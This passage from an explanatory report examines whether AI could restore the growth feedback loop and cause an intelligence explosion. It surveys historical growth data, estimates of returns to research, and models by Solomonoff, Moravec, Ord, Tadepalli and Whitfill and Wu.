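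US incomes have grown much faster than that, and they kept growing at a similar rate while population growth fell fourfold. Jones replies that the United States has not been in its steady state. He estimates that population growth accounts for only about 20 percent of US growth in income per person since 1950. The rest came from changes that can't continue indefinitely, such as more years of schooling and a rising share of people doing research. Once these end, growth would fall from 2 percent a year to about 0.3 percent.

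The outlook is worse if population shrinks. In United Nations figures from 2019, women averaged 1.7 children in high-income countries and in China, below the roughly 2.1 needed for a stable population. If the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year, all future research will add up to 100 years of research at today's level. Jones calculates that income per person would then level off at 60 to 90 percent above today's level.

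That outcome could be a long way off. Fewer than 10 million people work full time in research, only one or two in every thousand. Jones estimates that training far more researchers in countries such as China and India could add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth for a century. Without AI or a recovery in birth rates, though, the theory predicts an eventual slowdown.

### How AI could restore the feedback

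AI could restore the feedback between output and ideas, which broke when higher output stopped leading to more people. In the old feedback, ideas raised output, output supported more people, and people had more ideas. Davidson argues that if AI can do people's work in both production and research, output can instead pay for more AI systems, which produce more ideas. Because the old feedback accelerated growth, he thinks the new one should too. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made a similar argument in 2023.

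The new feedback could also be much faster. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* points out that doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility, but that this limit might not apply if machines can replace human labour.

Growth could keep accelerating even if ideas keep getting harder to find. Roodman analyses an economy in which output pays for more of every input except natural resources, which stay fixed and earn a tenth of income. Growth can keep accelerating as long as β is below 10. He estimates from US data that β is about 4 when research is measured by spending adjusted for consumer prices. Growth can therefore be explosive when output pays for more workers, even if ideas get harder to find at a rate that would lead to slow growth with a fixed population.

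These calculations assume that AI replaces people well enough that no essential human task limits output. Davidson considers explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain, and stagnation highly plausible. Statisticians don't count AI systems as people, so if the acceleration came, nearly all the extra growth would appear as growth per person, unlike in the old acceleration. This would be true even if much of the output were chips and power plants.

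### Disputes over the historical curve

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, found very little support for the claim that growth was hyperbolic before the industrial revolution. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. He also examined newer archaeological data, and the best-grounded series were, if anything, weak evidence against hyperbolic growth.

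A further problem is that researchers partly construct early output figures from population figures. DeLong (1998) produced an output series going back a million years by inferring incomes from population growth. Roodman rejected that method but filled gaps before 1500 by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows incomes falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, even though historians think European incomes rose after the Black Death. A smooth relation between output and population in these centuries partly results from the method.

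Kremer replies that random errors would hide the pattern he found, not create it. If the population estimate for one year is too low, growth after that year will look too fast, which makes small populations seem to grow quickly. Roodman also tested for large errors by raising or lowering the oldest figures by a factor of up to 2.7, with smaller changes for later ones. The median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. But this test shifts the whole early curve in one direction, so it can't show what would happen if the curve's shape were wrong.

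In the comments on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Garfinkel reported that his estimate of the exponent B ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5 using population data up to 1700, so he could not rule out steady exponential growth. Another commenter objected that growth could not have been steady for the whole period. If output grew fivefold from AD 1 to 1700, the same rate would have produced 13,000-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years, far more than anyone believes happened. But if output only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth, which is much more plausible. The case for acceleration between the agricultural and industrial revolutions therefore depends heavily on an uncertain estimate of output in AD 1.

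The economist Robin Hanson proposed that history consists of a few long periods of steady growth with sudden jumps between them. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) fits world output with three such periods, or modes. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and industry has an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years. The model's average error is 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbolic curve. Some of that advantage comes from having more adjustable numbers, eight compared with at most three for a hyperbolic curve.

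A history of separate growth modes does not make another acceleration unlikely. Hanson calculates that if the next jump were like the earlier ones, output would double about every one to two weeks, and the jump could come within a century. This calculation extrapolates from very few transitions. His model also implied that growth would keep speeding up as the industrial mode took over, starting from around 2000, when output was doubling about every 15 years. The next doubling took 19 years, so the acceleration that both Hanson's model and Roodman's predicted did not happen.

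In his reply to Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and he sees a significant possibility that all of these episodes are in the past. But he argues that Garfinkel mostly tests whether B equals 1, even though any value above 0 is enough for an explosion. He also knows of no simple theory that explains why the episodes occurred.

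Historians have detailed theories about the industrial revolution. Robert Allen's, which Garfinkel summarises in the same discussion, is that expanding trade made English wages unusually high while coal was unusually cheap. It was therefore profitable in England to invent machines that saved labour by burning coal, when it would not have been elsewhere. Maize and potatoes from the Americas, a one-time gain, also contributed much to population growth in the preceding centuries. If this is right, the most important acceleration in the record is weak evidence about what happens when the number of inventors grows.

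One reply is that coal mattered little before the 19th century, but growth had already sped up in the preceding centuries. A larger, better-connected population could have helped create the trade and skills in Allen's account. The two explanations are partly compatible, and we can't tell from world totals how much each contributed.

Garfinkel also points out that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if researchers estimate a key parameter from more recent data. We can see why by combining Jones's equation with Malthus's assumption about land, which makes the exponent B for population equal to λ − β × land's share of income. If λ is 1 and β is 3, B is zero and growth is exponential when land's share is one third, but B is 0.7 and growth is hyperbolic when the share is one tenth.

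This weakens the historical evidence more than it weakens the case for explosive growth from AI. Farmers needed land to feed every additional person, and land was scarce. If fixed natural resources matter less for making chips and robots than land did for growing food, AI could produce hyperbolic growth even if growth was never hyperbolic in the farming era.

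## Records of research effort: exponential inputs and steady progress

Modern records of research are much better than estimates of ancient populations. Statisticians have tracked research spending and productivity for decades, so economists can compare research effort with the resulting progress. In many fields, effort has grown exponentially while progress has stayed steady or slowed.

### What happened to research productivity

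*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known comparison of this kind. It treats growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth each researcher produces. To count researchers across the US economy, it divides spending on research and other intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. If spending doubles only because salaries double, the count stays the same.

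Between the 1930s and the 2000s, the effective number of researchers rose 23-fold and research productivity fell by a factor of 41. TFP growth therefore fell to a little over half its earlier rate.

That fall could have happened because the economy shifted towards industries where progress is slow, so Bloom and colleagues also studied individual products. By the 2010s, keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat kept rising fairly steadily while research productivity in these crops fell by about 5 percent a year. Research effort on new drugs rose about ninefold from 1970, and the number of new types of drug approved per researcher fell by a factor of five.

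Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether this means ideas are getting harder to find, since the result depends on measuring progress in percentage terms. The objection is strong for chips but much weaker for the whole economy. The number of transistors per chip grew about a million-fold over forty years of Moore's law, so each researcher now adds tens of thousands of times as many transistors as in the early 1970s. In the whole economy, TFP would have had to rise 41-fold to keep each researcher's absolute contribution constant, and it rose far less.

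### How to estimate r

The same records yield r, the returns to research, which is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the idea production function from the previous section, r equals λ/β. When effort and technology have both grown at steady rates for a long time, r is technology's growth rate divided by effort's. If effort grows 4 percent a year and TFP grows 1.3 percent, r is about 0.3. Doubling cumulative effort then raises TFP by about 25 percent, and doubling TFP takes roughly eight times the cumulative effort.

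Moore's law gives a very different value of r, about 5, because transistor density doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers doubled about four times. Research productivity fell in both cases, but this only means that β is above 0, not that r is below 1.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares this simple division with statistical methods that fit the whole history of a field. Its software estimates measure how much less computation a program needs for the same result.

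| Field | r from dividing growth rates | r from fitting a model | Uncertainty of the fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| US TFP, 1948–2014 | 0.27 | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 |
| Stockfish, a chess program | 2.4 | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming | 1.5 | 1.1 | 90% interval 0.2 to 3.1 |
| SAT solvers, which solve logic puzzles | 4.2 | 3.5 | 90% interval 1.3 to 6.9 |

The two methods nearly agree for TFP but differ by a factor of three for Stockfish. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year, while the number of tests its developers ran each day grew by 23 percent. In a young project, cumulative effort grows much faster than daily effort because there is little earlier work. Dividing efficiency growth by the growth of daily effort therefore overstates the returns.

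Deciding what counts as research effort is often harder than doing the arithmetic. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but that price depended on research into generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they didn't know how to add up the relevant work. The efficiency of chess programs could depend on the few people improving the best ones or on everyone who works on game-playing software. If faster computers also helped, a count of people misses part of the effort.

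For TFP, Erdil and colleagues found only weak evidence that measured research effort affects progress. Effort and TFP both rose so smoothly that their correlation is 0.97, so the 67 years of data are about as informative as three independent observations for separating λ from β. A test could not reject the hypothesis that λ is zero (p = 0.13), in which case more researchers would make no difference. The small standard error in the table applies only if λ is above zero. There are good reasons to believe that research raises productivity, but they come from outside these data.

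### Parallel work and delays

A ratio of growth rates can't show how well research can be done in parallel. An r of 0.3 could mean λ is 1 and β is 3.3, or λ is 0.5 and β is 1.7. Both pairs give the same forecast for steady growth. But if AI suddenly multiplied the number of researchers by 100, progress would at first speed up 100-fold in the first case and only tenfold in the second, where researchers would duplicate each other's work. Bloom and colleagues assume λ is 1. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort at any one time.

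In the equation, research also raises technology immediately, although a discovery may take decades to affect TFP. This delay matters only if the growth rate of effort has changed, in which case it can alter r a great deal. Suppose effort grew by 6 percent a year in one generation and by 3 percent in the next, when TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year. Dividing TFP growth by effort growth in the same generation gives an r of 0.4, but if research takes a generation to affect TFP, the correct divisor is 6 percent and r is 0.2.

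### Chollet's argument from linear science

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (November 2017), François Chollet used the contrast between growing research effort and steady progress to argue against an intelligence explosion. He noted that science already improves itself, since discoveries give scientists better tools for making more discoveries. The resources going into science have also grown exponentially. Yet he judged that physics advanced about as much from 1900 to 1950 as from 1950 to 2000, and that mathematics was moving no faster than in 1920. He attributed this to bottlenecks that self-improving systems run into. As knowledge grows, training takes longer, researchers specialise more narrowly, and coordinating them becomes harder. He expected AI that improves AI to meet similar limits.

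His comparisons of different periods are impressions, and people could reasonably weigh quantum mechanics against later discoveries differently. But five years earlier, *The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012) had offered a simple model to explain the pattern. A field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and each requiring a random amount of effort between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time, and each puts 100 units of effort into the most valuable discoveries still available. On average, the first researcher's discoveries were worth 801 points, the second's 310 and the third's 246. Chollet describes this as an exponential decline, which only exponentially growing effort could offset.

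His numbers fall much more slowly than in an exponential decline, which would have given the third researcher a gain of about 120 points. His assumptions imply that the total value discovered should grow with the square root of effort until researchers have spent about a third of the effort needed to exhaust the field. This predicts gains of about 816, 338 and 259 for the first three researchers, close to what he found. His model therefore gives a power law with an r of ½, so exponentially growing effort would produce exponentially growing knowledge, at half the rate, until the field began to run out.

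Chollet also modelled an AI that studies AI and rewrites itself. Each discovery speeds up its research, but is worth only a fixed fraction of the one before. The AI's total gains approach a ceiling, and it stagnates unless someone keeps increasing its computing resources exponentially. If we use the square-root rule instead and assume that the AI's research speed is proportional to what it has discovered, the AI progresses at a constant rate until the field runs out. It still doesn't explode, because r is below 1, but the model doesn't show that this would be true of AI research. Chollet says he chose the random values because he had no data, and tells readers to treat the model as something they read on a random blog.

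### Yudkowsky's reply that brains stayed the same

In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent science has progressed linearly, but he blames human bureaucracies and doubts that a single well-coordinated AI would have the same problem. He also disputes Chollet's claim that self-improving systems don't grow exponentially in practice, pointing out that world GDP has. Both could be right about the same history, since scientific knowledge and GDP are measured on different scales.

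Yudkowsky made his main reply earlier, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He argued that the important question is how much a mind gains by reinvesting its abilities in improving itself, which he called returns on cognitive reinvestment. Throughout recorded history, people have reinvested their discoveries in better tools, schools and laboratories, but have never been able to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better-designed minds. An AI could improve all three. He therefore thinks that extending a trend produced by human researchers is similar to the mistake, identified by the economist Robert Lucas in 1976, of assuming that a statistical relationship will hold after the policy behind it changes.

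Yudkowsky illustrates this with Moore's law. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the engineers were programs running on those computers, the next doubling would take nine months and the one after that four and a half, and infinitely many doublings would take 36 months in total. He doesn't offer this as a forecast, and he expects better algorithms to matter more than faster chips.

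The calculation leaves out the growing number of human engineers, but we can add it using data from Bloom and colleagues. Research effort rose 18-fold over about 20 doublings, so each doubling took about 15 percent more research than the last. Engineers running as software would still finish infinitely many doublings in about 43 months if they never had to wait for factories or experiments. But with the r of 0.3 estimated for the whole economy, each doubling of technology requires about eight times the previous cumulative effort. Engineers who became twice as fast after each doubling would then take about four times as long over each one as over the last. Whether progress explodes or slows down when researchers run on computers therefore depends on r.

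Yudkowsky would object that r measures only the returns to adding researchers of the same kind. He expects faster or larger minds to contribute more than additional ones, and better-designed minds to contribute the most, since no number of chimpanzees could do a human scientist's job. If he is right, an r estimated from a growing human workforce understates what AI could achieve by improving its own design.

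### Evidence from brain size, speed and population

Yudkowsky uses human evolution to estimate the value of better minds. Human brains are about four times as large as those of chimpanzees and use about a fifth of the body's energy. When more efficient brain circuits evolved, brains could have shrunk and saved energy without losing any abilities. They grew instead, so additional thinking must still have been worth the energy it used. Yudkowsky also argues that the later steps towards modern humans would have taken ten times as long as the earlier ones if each gain in intelligence required exponentially more selection, and that they did not.

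This is reasonable evidence that intelligence can grow without exponentially larger brains, as long as their design improves too. It is weak evidence of how large the returns are. Yudkowsky accepts that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees probably lies in how their brains work. Language also allowed people to accumulate knowledge across generations, and a species may get a gain that large only once. And if selection for intelligence became stronger over time, as he thinks it probably did, later steps would have looked easier than they were.

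Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and he calculates that physics would allow the same thinking to run at least a million times faster. Faster thinking would help little in astronomy or particle physics, where researchers already wait for time on telescopes and accelerators. But most laboratories close at night, which suggests that they depend more on their researchers' time than on their instruments. Even he expected large losses to bottlenecks. In 2017, he guessed that making AI researchers think 1,000 times faster might speed up AI progress 50-fold, while giving today's researchers computers 1,000 times faster would speed it up at most fivefold.

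Yudkowsky's example of a field limited only by thinking speed was pure mathematics. Chollet's claim of steady progress has held up worst in that field, because AI helped to solve a series of famous problems in 2026. Those results show that progress can speed up sharply when the researchers are no longer all human, but they aren't evidence of a self-sustaining explosion. People supplied the computing power, and solving the problems did not itself produce better AI.

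Yudkowsky uses the evidence on population to argue that people combine their efforts inefficiently. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game against a team of more than 50,000 people, who discussed moves online and voted on them. The team played much better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky infers that thousands of brains connected only by speech can lose to a single brain, whereas AI systems could copy one player's skill to all the others. He later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, and acknowledged that this substantially weakens the example.

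He suggests four reasons why adding scientists has sped up science so little. Problems may get harder as fast as scientists join, or discoveries may have to come one after another, so that extra people can't make them come sooner. Established scientists may resist new ideas until they retire. Universities may be much better at producing PhDs than at producing people who make discoveries. The first two would also slow a large population of AI researchers, but the last two might not. A total count of researchers doesn't show how much each contributes, so the bureaucratic explanation remains possible but unproven.

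### Hanson's reply that innovations spread

Robin Hanson, who described history as a sequence of growth modes, debated these questions with Yudkowsky. In Yudkowsky's account, Hanson thinks growth comes from many innovations, with each inventor contributing a tiny share. In this view, an AI developer would usually gain more by selling an improvement to everyone than by keeping it to itself, and competitors could catch up cheaply by copying. AI would therefore progress at the speed of a whole economy of people and machines, and no single system could improve itself far ahead of the rest.

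Hanson also objected to Yudkowsky's method, arguing that people who reason about the distant future should rely on concepts that have proved useful on familiar problems and be wary of new ones that nobody can measure. Yudkowsky replied that forecasters who extend measured trends reach incompatible answers depending on the trend they choose. Ray Kurzweil extended Moore's law, while Hanson extended the transitions to farming and industry.

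If Hanson is right about how innovations spread, records covering a whole field or economy are the right ones for measuring returns to research, because they include the benefit each inventor gets from others' work. He still expects fast growth once computers can run copies of human minds, with the world economy doubling somewhere between every month and every year. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about whether one project could pull far ahead of the others, and much less about whether growth could accelerate.

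### A power law or a logarithm?

Chollet's summary of science, that exponential resources produce linear progress, describes logarithmic returns. A power law with an r of 0.3 fits the TFP record about as well. If the first tenfold increase in cumulative effort doubles technology, a 23-fold increase raises it to 2.6 times its starting level under the power law and 2.4 times under logarithmic returns. Errors in measuring TFP could easily hide that difference. After a millionfold increase, however, technology reaches 63 times its starting level under the power law and only seven times under logarithmic returns.

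Whether an r of 0.3 allows explosive growth depends on how strongly output responds to capital. Erdil and colleagues analyse an economy that uses its capital for both production and research. Growth explodes if the sum of r and capital's exponent in production is above 1. The exponent is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1 percent. With an exponent of one third, roughly capital's share of income today, the sum is only 0.63. In Roodman's economy, where only natural resources stay fixed, the exponent is 0.9, so the sum is 1.2 and growth explodes.

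A software intelligence explosion has a stricter condition, because developers can't add chips. Doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, but progress accelerates only if r for AI software is above 1. We can infer little about that r from the value for the whole economy, because TFP combines chips with haircuts and road building, and r varies from about 0.3 for TFP to 5 for transistor density. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software probably improves faster than the research effort behind it grows, which would put r above 1.

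## Models of AI improving AI: the conditions for an intelligence explosion

In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, who had worked on machine learning since the 1950s, asked what would happen once AI systems could do the work of computer scientists. He asked this before Yudkowsky imagined engineers who run on the computers they improve. In the simplest form of Solomonoff's idea, as Ord retells it, the first doubling of computer speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

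Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, also accounted for spending. He assumed that the computing power a dollar buys normally doubles every four years, and that the rate of improvement is proportional to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial. In his model, developers spend a fixed sum each year on adding artificial scientists. Once these equal the human scientists in number, the doubling time falls from four years to two. If the yearly budget at first buys as much research capacity as all the human scientists have, the number of scientists becomes infinite after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5.

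Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that his equations would fail before that point. He still thought it very likely that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in about 11 years. His model's weak assumption is that a given number of researchers always improves computers by the same percentage. This amounts to setting β to zero in the idea production function, but by the 2010s keeping up Moore's law took 18 times as many researchers.

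### How much feedback is enough?

The roboticist Hans Moravec tested how much this result depends on its assumptions. He called the runaway a technological singularity, a term the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had popularised. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) models the world's knowledge about computers and the speed of those computers, and assumes that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed by a fixed factor. If a constant number of people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add the knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, both knowledge and speed reach infinity at a finite date, even though knowledge is only the logarithm of speed.

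Moravec considered this version too optimistic, because new discoveries often replace old ones instead of multiplying their effect. Knowledge grows exponentially if speed is proportional to knowledge, but it again becomes infinite in a finite time if speed is proportional to the square of knowledge. The squared relationship could hold if knowledge increased both the power of each computer and the number of computers.

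Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked for the boundary between these cases. Suppose technology x starts at 1 and improves at a speed of x^p. If p is above 1, x becomes infinite in a finite time, which is 1 unit if p is 2 and 100 units if p is 1.01. But if x improves at a speed of x × (1 + log x), it never becomes infinite, even though this speed also rises more than proportionally with x. It grows as a double exponential, meaning that its logarithm grows exponentially, as in the sequence 10, 100, 10,000, 100,000,000. If the factor (1 + log x) is squared, x again becomes infinite in a finite time.

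Ray Kurzweil preferred the double exponential. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), he justifies the extra logarithm with a network effect, in which a network's value to each user rises with the logarithm of the number of users. He found it hard to imagine infinite knowledge arising from finite matter and energy. He also argued that the data fitted a double exponential, since the doubling time of computer power had fallen from three years early in the 20th century to two years mid-century and one year by 2005. That trend did not last, because conventional processors soon began to improve much more slowly.

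### The condition that r exceeds 1

Recent models mostly leave chips out of the loop, because new factories take years to build. They let A stand for the efficiency of AI software and assume that AI can do all the research. The number of AI researchers is then C × A, where C is a fixed stock of compute. If we put this number into the idea production function in place of human researchers, we get

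growth rate of A = (C × A)^λ / A^β = C^λ × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises as A rises if λ is greater than β, which means r = λ/β is greater than 1. Each doubling of cumulative research then more than doubles efficiency, which provides more than the next doubling of research requires. If r is below 1, each round of progress provides less than the next round requires, and growth slows.

Ord uses r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β. Both quantities pass 1 when λ passes β, but they otherwise differ. For instance, when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 by this report's definition and 1.1 by Ord's.

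The table shows what r implies if λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| r | Tenth doubling takes | Infinitely many doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 31 months | forever |
| 1 | 12 months | forever |
| 1.2 | 6.4 months | 15 years |
| 2 | 1.8 months | 5.3 years |
| 4 | 0.7 months | 3.7 years |

When r is just above the threshold, growth accelerates only gradually at first. With r at 1.2, the first ten doublings take seven and a half years, compared with ten years at a constant pace.

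If r is below 1, the acceleration doesn't sustain itself, but a large initial jump can still produce a burst of progress in the first year or two. Suppose developers switch to AI researchers who together do 100 times as much work as the people they replace. With λ at 0.6, progress immediately becomes about 16 times as fast. If r is 0.8 and each later doubling of efficiency takes 11 percent longer than the last, efficiency still rises a thousandfold in about 13 months.

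*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) relies on a jump of this kind. It estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year and that the cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast, partly because developers keep buying chips. Once AI labour catches up with human research effort, overall research effort should grow far faster, which could bring a century of technological progress in under ten years. The argument doesn't require r to exceed 1, but it assumes that AI labour is a good substitute for human researchers.

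### What logarithmic returns would do

A logarithm can enter these equations in several places, with very different results. Suppose first that the absolute speed of progress is proportional to log A. If efficiency gains 10 units a year when A is 10, it gains 20 a year when A is 100 and only 40 a year when A is 10,000. The path is barely steeper than a straight line, and the percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

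If the growth rate is instead proportional to log A, the speed of progress is proportional to A × log A, which gives the double exponential described by Moravec and Kurzweil. Ord thinks this could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their total number, because they learn a little from one another. He points out that this case is fragile, since growth would fall below a double exponential if ideas got even slightly harder to find.

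Altman's logarithm describes intelligence, so its effect depends on how intelligence turns into research. If useful research were proportional to his measure of intelligence, it would be proportional to the logarithm of effective compute. For an AI developer with fixed chips, log A would then replace C × A in the equation above, and growth would eventually slow for any β above zero. If useful research is exponential in the same measure, it follows a power law in effective compute, and the explosion condition can hold. We can't determine which is right from scaling curves, because they measure only loss and test scores.

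### Changing the scale and counting the cycles

Ord asks how long A takes to pass through every level up to infinity. Each small gain in A takes a time equal to the gain divided by the speed of progress at that level. If these times add up to a finite total, A becomes infinite at a finite date.

If A passes every finite level by a given date, so does log A. For example, if A improves at a speed of A², it grows hyperbolically and reaches infinity at a finite date. B = log A then improves at a speed of e^B and reaches infinity on the same date. The choice between A and log A can therefore affect whether growth counts as faster than exponential, but not whether it diverges.

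This holds only if both measures rise without limit together. Efficiency could go to infinity while a broader measure of intelligence stayed finite, because unlimited compute might not help with tasks whose answers developers can't reliably score. Much recent progress came from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and Ord suspects that performance may level off on other tasks.

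Ord's other main result is that AI capability can't become infinite in finite time if each improvement cycle takes a fixed time. The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in cycles. A person or an AI has to design a change, train or modify a model, and test it before the new model can contribute to research. If every cycle takes a month, only 12 happen in a year, and 12 finite improvements can't add up to infinity. A feedback rule that gives hyperbolic growth in continuous time, such as A increasing at a rate of A², gives only double exponential growth when each cycle takes a fixed time.

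Divergence therefore requires the time per cycle to fall towards zero fast enough for the total time to stay finite. If successive cycles take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, and only finitely many cycles finish by any given date. If they take a year, half a year, a quarter of a year, an eighth of a year and so on, infinitely many finish within two years. A then becomes infinite even if every cycle adds only the same small amount to it.

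Ord thinks cycle times will almost certainly reach a minimum. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades, and designing a better pretraining run takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the instructions and tools around it in seconds, but these are only a small part of the system, and the possible improvements to them should soon run out. He expects growth to speed up while AI shortens the cycles, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off.

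Ord's analysis implies that returns measured over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out divergent growth without strong assumptions, because divergence depends on the whole future relation between A and its speed. Even accelerating growth may not diverge. If a measure of AI grew 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the one after, and so on forever, it would never become infinite. Ord still counts high measured returns as some evidence for an explosion.

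For most practical purposes, how much AI speeds up research matters more than whether progress diverges. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up then stayed constant, the world would get a decade of AI progress every year.

### Estimates of r for AI software

In a 2025 Forethought study of AI software, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used data from several domains to estimate that r is between 1 and 4. Tadepalli lists this estimate alongside two later ones from 2025, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and adds a new one.

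| Estimate | What improved | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several domains | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

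Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. The estimates are also less independent than they look, because researchers reuse a small number of datasets on efficiency and staff.

Tadepalli's own value of r depends heavily on the estimate of efficiency growth. It is the logarithm of yearly efficiency growth, about 2.5-fold, divided by the logarithm of yearly growth in research staff at leading developers, about 2.4-fold. The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four estimates. Used one at a time, they give an r of 1.36 from the falling cost of answering graduate-level science questions, 1.15 from the compute needed for pretraining, 1.07 from computer vision, and only 0.10 from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, counting just the software improvements that help equally at every scale.

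That lowest value may be too low for an explosion with fixed chips. It excludes improvements that paid off only as developers used more compute, but developers already have enormous amounts of compute and could still find new methods suited to that scale without adding more. The experiments don't measure how many such methods remain.

The estimate of r depends as much on how we measure research effort. Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by about 23 percent a year, and using that figure would raise r to about 4.4. If we count compute used for experiments as part of research effort, r falls to 0.8. The same uncertainty about who and what to count affected the estimates for chess programs.

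If the central value of 1.07 is exactly right, λ is 1 and progress starts at its historical pace, efficiency would be improving about 3.7-fold a year after five years, up from 2.5-fold at the start. In the model, it would become infinite about 17 years after the start. An initial jump in the number of researchers would make all of this happen sooner. Without one, the first few years of an intelligence explosion would look much like a period of fast but ordinary progress.

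### Efficiency and capability

In the simple equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates two kinds of improvement: capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, how much research a unit of compute produces on those tasks.

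An intelligence explosion needs gains in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, as in the growth models with bottlenecks. Gains in capability alone leave developers spreading the same number of AI researchers over more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they increase the number of AI researchers when the stock of chips is fixed.

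Tadepalli measures capability by combining METR's time horizon with the spread of task lengths in METR's test suite. In that suite, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the remaining human-only work. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the horizon's growth to software and sets the elasticity of substitution between research tasks at 0.61. The result is a capability return of 3.45, with a 95 percent interval of 0.60 to 8.22. As with r, a value above 1 supports an explosion.

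This figure is less certain than its distance from 1 suggests. The 60 percent depends on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and METR's tasks are tidier than real research. Nobody has measured the elasticity for AI research, so Tadepalli uses a value from models of the whole economy.

Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of the draws. Tadepalli stresses that the ranges only reflect how widely published estimates differ, so this share is not the probability of an explosion. The more robust finding is that efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80 percent of draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24 percent. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for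 efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

The model leaves out some routes to an explosion and some obstacles to one. An AI that chose research directions far better than any person would count only as more efficient at that task. One missing obstacle is the wait for chips to test ideas, because the only compute in the model is what runs the AI researchers.

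### Can researchers replace experiments?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, include that missing obstacle by modelling research as a combination of cognitive labour and compute for experiments. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is above 1, more cognitive labour can make up for limited compute, and the condition for an explosion is again that r exceeds 1. If the elasticity is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

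The condition is also demanding in the borderline case, where the elasticity is exactly 1. There, r multiplied by labour's share of research costs must exceed 1. Tadepalli cites an estimate that compute makes up about two thirds of research spending, in which case r would have to exceed 3.

To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, salaries rose while the price of a computing operation fell steeply. If a company responds to such a change by using far more compute per employee, compute and labor are probably good substitutes.

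Their baseline estimate of the elasticity is 2.58, which would leave an explosion possible. But useful experiments may have needed more compute as models grew. When Whitfill and Wu instead measured compute by the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest models, the estimate was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The two estimates differ because each operation became much cheaper relative to staff while each full-sized experiment became more expensive.

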